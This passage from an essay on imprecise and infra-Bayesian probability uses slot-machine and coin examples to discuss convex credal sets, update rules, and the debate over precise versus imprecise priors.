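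For example, suppose a slot machine has a hidden dial with 100 positions and pays with a chance of k/100 when the dial is at position k. The dial moves in a complicated way, and a lamp is lit whenever the dial is above 50. A gambler who can see only the lamp can use the law that the machine pays with a chance between 0.51 and 1 when the lamp is on, and between 0.01 and 0.50 when it is off. This law is true however the dial moves, so its guarantees hold for the real machine. If four lamps divided the dial into quarters, she would be guaranteed a chance of at least 0.76 in the top quarter.

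The grouping determines the end points here, so nobody has to set them by judgment. Someone still has to choose the grouping, and a lamp that divided the dial into odd and even positions would give the gambler almost no information. The construction also starts from environments that the agent can't compute with, so a designer who knows how the dial works could derive the law, but the gambler can't. For an agent in the open world, Kosoy's suggestion is a reason to think that a good prior over laws exists, but it doesn't explain how the agent would get one.

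### Constraints that are not convex

Infra-Bayesian laws use convex sets. Kyburg and Pittarelli, in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, objected that convex sets can't express some natural constraints. Independence is the standard example. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and two flips are independent in either case. The equal average of the two distributions gives each flip a 0.5 probability of heads, but it gives two heads a probability of (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, while independent flips would give 0.25. A convex set that contains both original distributions must also contain this average, even though the average violates independence.

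The extra members don't affect a single choice, because averages never change a set's worst case. A ticket that pays a dollar for two heads is worth 4 cents in the worst case with or without the averages.

Once the agent sees evidence, the answer depends on the update rule. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, the averages are still harmless. After one head, the equal average gives a second head a probability of 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This holds in general, because updating an average gives an average of the updated distributions, with new weights.

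But an agent might discard distributions that fit the data badly. Suppose it sees three heads and drops every distribution that gave them less than a tenth of the probability that the best one did. Without the averages, only the bias of 0.8 survives, and the agent will pay up to 80 cents for a one-dollar ticket on heads. With the averages, one that began with a weight of only 3/35 on the bias of 0.8 just survives. After updating, it gives the next head a probability of 5/7, so the agent will pay only up to 71 cents. Kyburg and Pittarelli's objection has some force here because the averages change the agent's behaviour.

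The infra-Bayesian update rule doesn't have this problem. In the finite setting of Aryal and colleagues, each member of the generalised set consists of a probability distribution μ with a scale factor λ, and an offset b. Let L be 1 for histories that agree with the new observation and 0 for the others, and let g be the return that the agent gets from each history. Before a final rescaling, the update is

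$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longmapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

The scaled distribution keeps only the histories that are still possible, and the expected return from the others is added to the offset. Both operations are linear, so updating an average gives the same average of the updates. Aryal and colleagues note that the set therefore never gains a new corner. Their program relies on this because it stores and updates only the corners that can affect a worst case.

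Convexity has a more serious effect on what an agent can learn. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster needs convex models, so an agent using the law "the flips are independent and have some fixed bias" must also accept every average of the distributions that satisfy it. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, for an infinite sequence of flips, these averages are exactly the distributions under which the order of heads and tails doesn't matter. The agent can therefore still assume that order is irrelevant, but no longer that the flips are independent.

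### Averaging over what a law leaves open

One of the averages in de Finetti's theorem is the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule of succession. A precise Bayesian can likewise take any law, spread probability over all the ways of completing it, and act on the average. That average belongs to the law's credal set, so she keeps whatever the law gets right and adds a definite prediction about everything else. If this works, an agent doesn't need the rest of the set.

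For a single pull at the slot machines, it works rather well. If the gambler spreads probability evenly over the chances that each law allows, arm 1 averages 0.8 under A and 0.5 under B, while arm 2 averages 0.5 under A and 0.7 under B. With weight w on A, the arms are worth

$$\text{arm 1: } 0.5+0.3\,w\qquad\qquad \text{arm 2: } 0.7-0.2\,w$$

These are equal at w = 0.4, which is also where the maxmin agent switches arms. The two agents rank the arms identically for every w, and their choices differ only when a sure payment is available. With equal weights on the laws, the Bayesian values arm 1 at 65 cents and the maxmin agent values it at 30, so only the maxmin agent would accept 40 cents not to play.

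The even spread is one choice among many. The gambler could instead spread probability evenly over the average number of pulls between payouts, which under B is between 1 and 2.5 for arm 2. Arm 2's average chance under B would then be ln(2.5)/1.5, or about 0.61, instead of 0.70. For an arm that may do anything, the number of pulls has no upper limit, so an even spread over it doesn't exist.

A long game makes the choice much harder because it has many more completions. An even spread over all strings of bits treats each bit as a fair coin flip and never learns anything. An uneven spread adds guesses, and a bad guess can make the agent reject a true rule, as happened with the zeros at even places. A more careful mixture avoided that failure, so averaging can work, but someone has to construct the right average for each kind of law.

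The average also makes the agent certain of things that the law doesn't support. *Modesty and Precision* discusses an argument about this by the philosopher Gordon Belot. Suppose a Bayesian watches an endless string of bits and wonders whether it will eventually repeat one block forever. Probability theory makes her certain in advance that her credence will tend to 1 if it does and to 0 if it doesn't. But as long as she never rules out either answer, a trickster can repeat a block until she is 90 percent sure of repetition, then break the pattern until she is 90 percent sure of the opposite, and so on forever. Her credence then never converges, even though she gave probability zero to any such failure.

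*Modesty and Precision* contrasts her with an imprecise Bayesian, whose beliefs are a set of probability functions. The set can include a distribution under which the trickster's string is certain, so the agent as a whole isn't sure that it won't occur. The essay also notes that everyone agrees a single prior can work for a well-defined question with plenty of background evidence. The dispute is over the precise view's more ambitious claim that it works for all questions in all contexts.

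Anthony DiGiovanni argued against precise priors in 2025 on more general grounds. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, which criticises the decision rule he uses, gives an example of his view. A rational agent might assign a probability range of 0.45–0.65 to the claim that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, without weighting the numbers in that range. Weighting them would bring back a precise probability, such as 0.55 if the weights were equal. DiGiovanni objects to that number because the agent has no reason to choose it over nearby ones, not because it's hard to find.

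Critics reply that the agent has no better reason to choose 0.45 and 0.65 as the ends of the range than to choose 0.55. They also argue that a precise prior can already express ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about a coin can put a distribution over its bias, and that nobody has shown what a set would add. A third reply is that being unable to justify 0.55 doesn't make it arbitrary, because people often have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians, for example, can frequently tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. The critics add that if unjustified numbers were a reason to suspend judgement about the distant future, they would also be a reason to suspend it about eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni answers that beliefs should be imprecise in nearly every real case, but that everyday choices come out the same wherever in the range the truth lies.

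The reply about end points succeeds against DiGiovanni's example, since an agent gets no series of trials to test whether 0.45 is too low. It works less well against the gambler with 200 laws. The reply about the coin assumes that the coin has a bias. In the doubling runs, a distribution over biases caused the trouble, so the critic would need a distribution over everything that might produce the flips. The appeal to unstated reasons is plausible where people have had practice and feedback, as mathematicians have, but it gives little support to a number that nobody has been able to check.

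Kosoy's case for sets doesn't depend on whether DiGiovanni is right. He objects to a precise number whenever the agent has no reason for it, while she objects to relying on complete models that the agent can't compute and that come with no guarantee when they're wrong. If an easy-to-compute average did well in every world that satisfied a law, her argument would give no reason to avoid it. Her 2017 forecaster assigns exact probabilities even to bits about which it has no information.

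They also differ over what to do with the set. Under DiGiovanni's maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. For the gambler with equal weights on A and B, arm 1's chance can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1 and arm 2's anywhere from 0.2 to 1, so both arms are permissible. The maxmin rule selects arm 1. When a reader asked Kosoy why she uses the worst case rather than, say, the best, she pointed to the guarantee a patient agent gets when a learnable class contains a true law. Best-case reasoning gives no such guarantee, and neither does maximality, which would let the gambler pull arm 2 forever.
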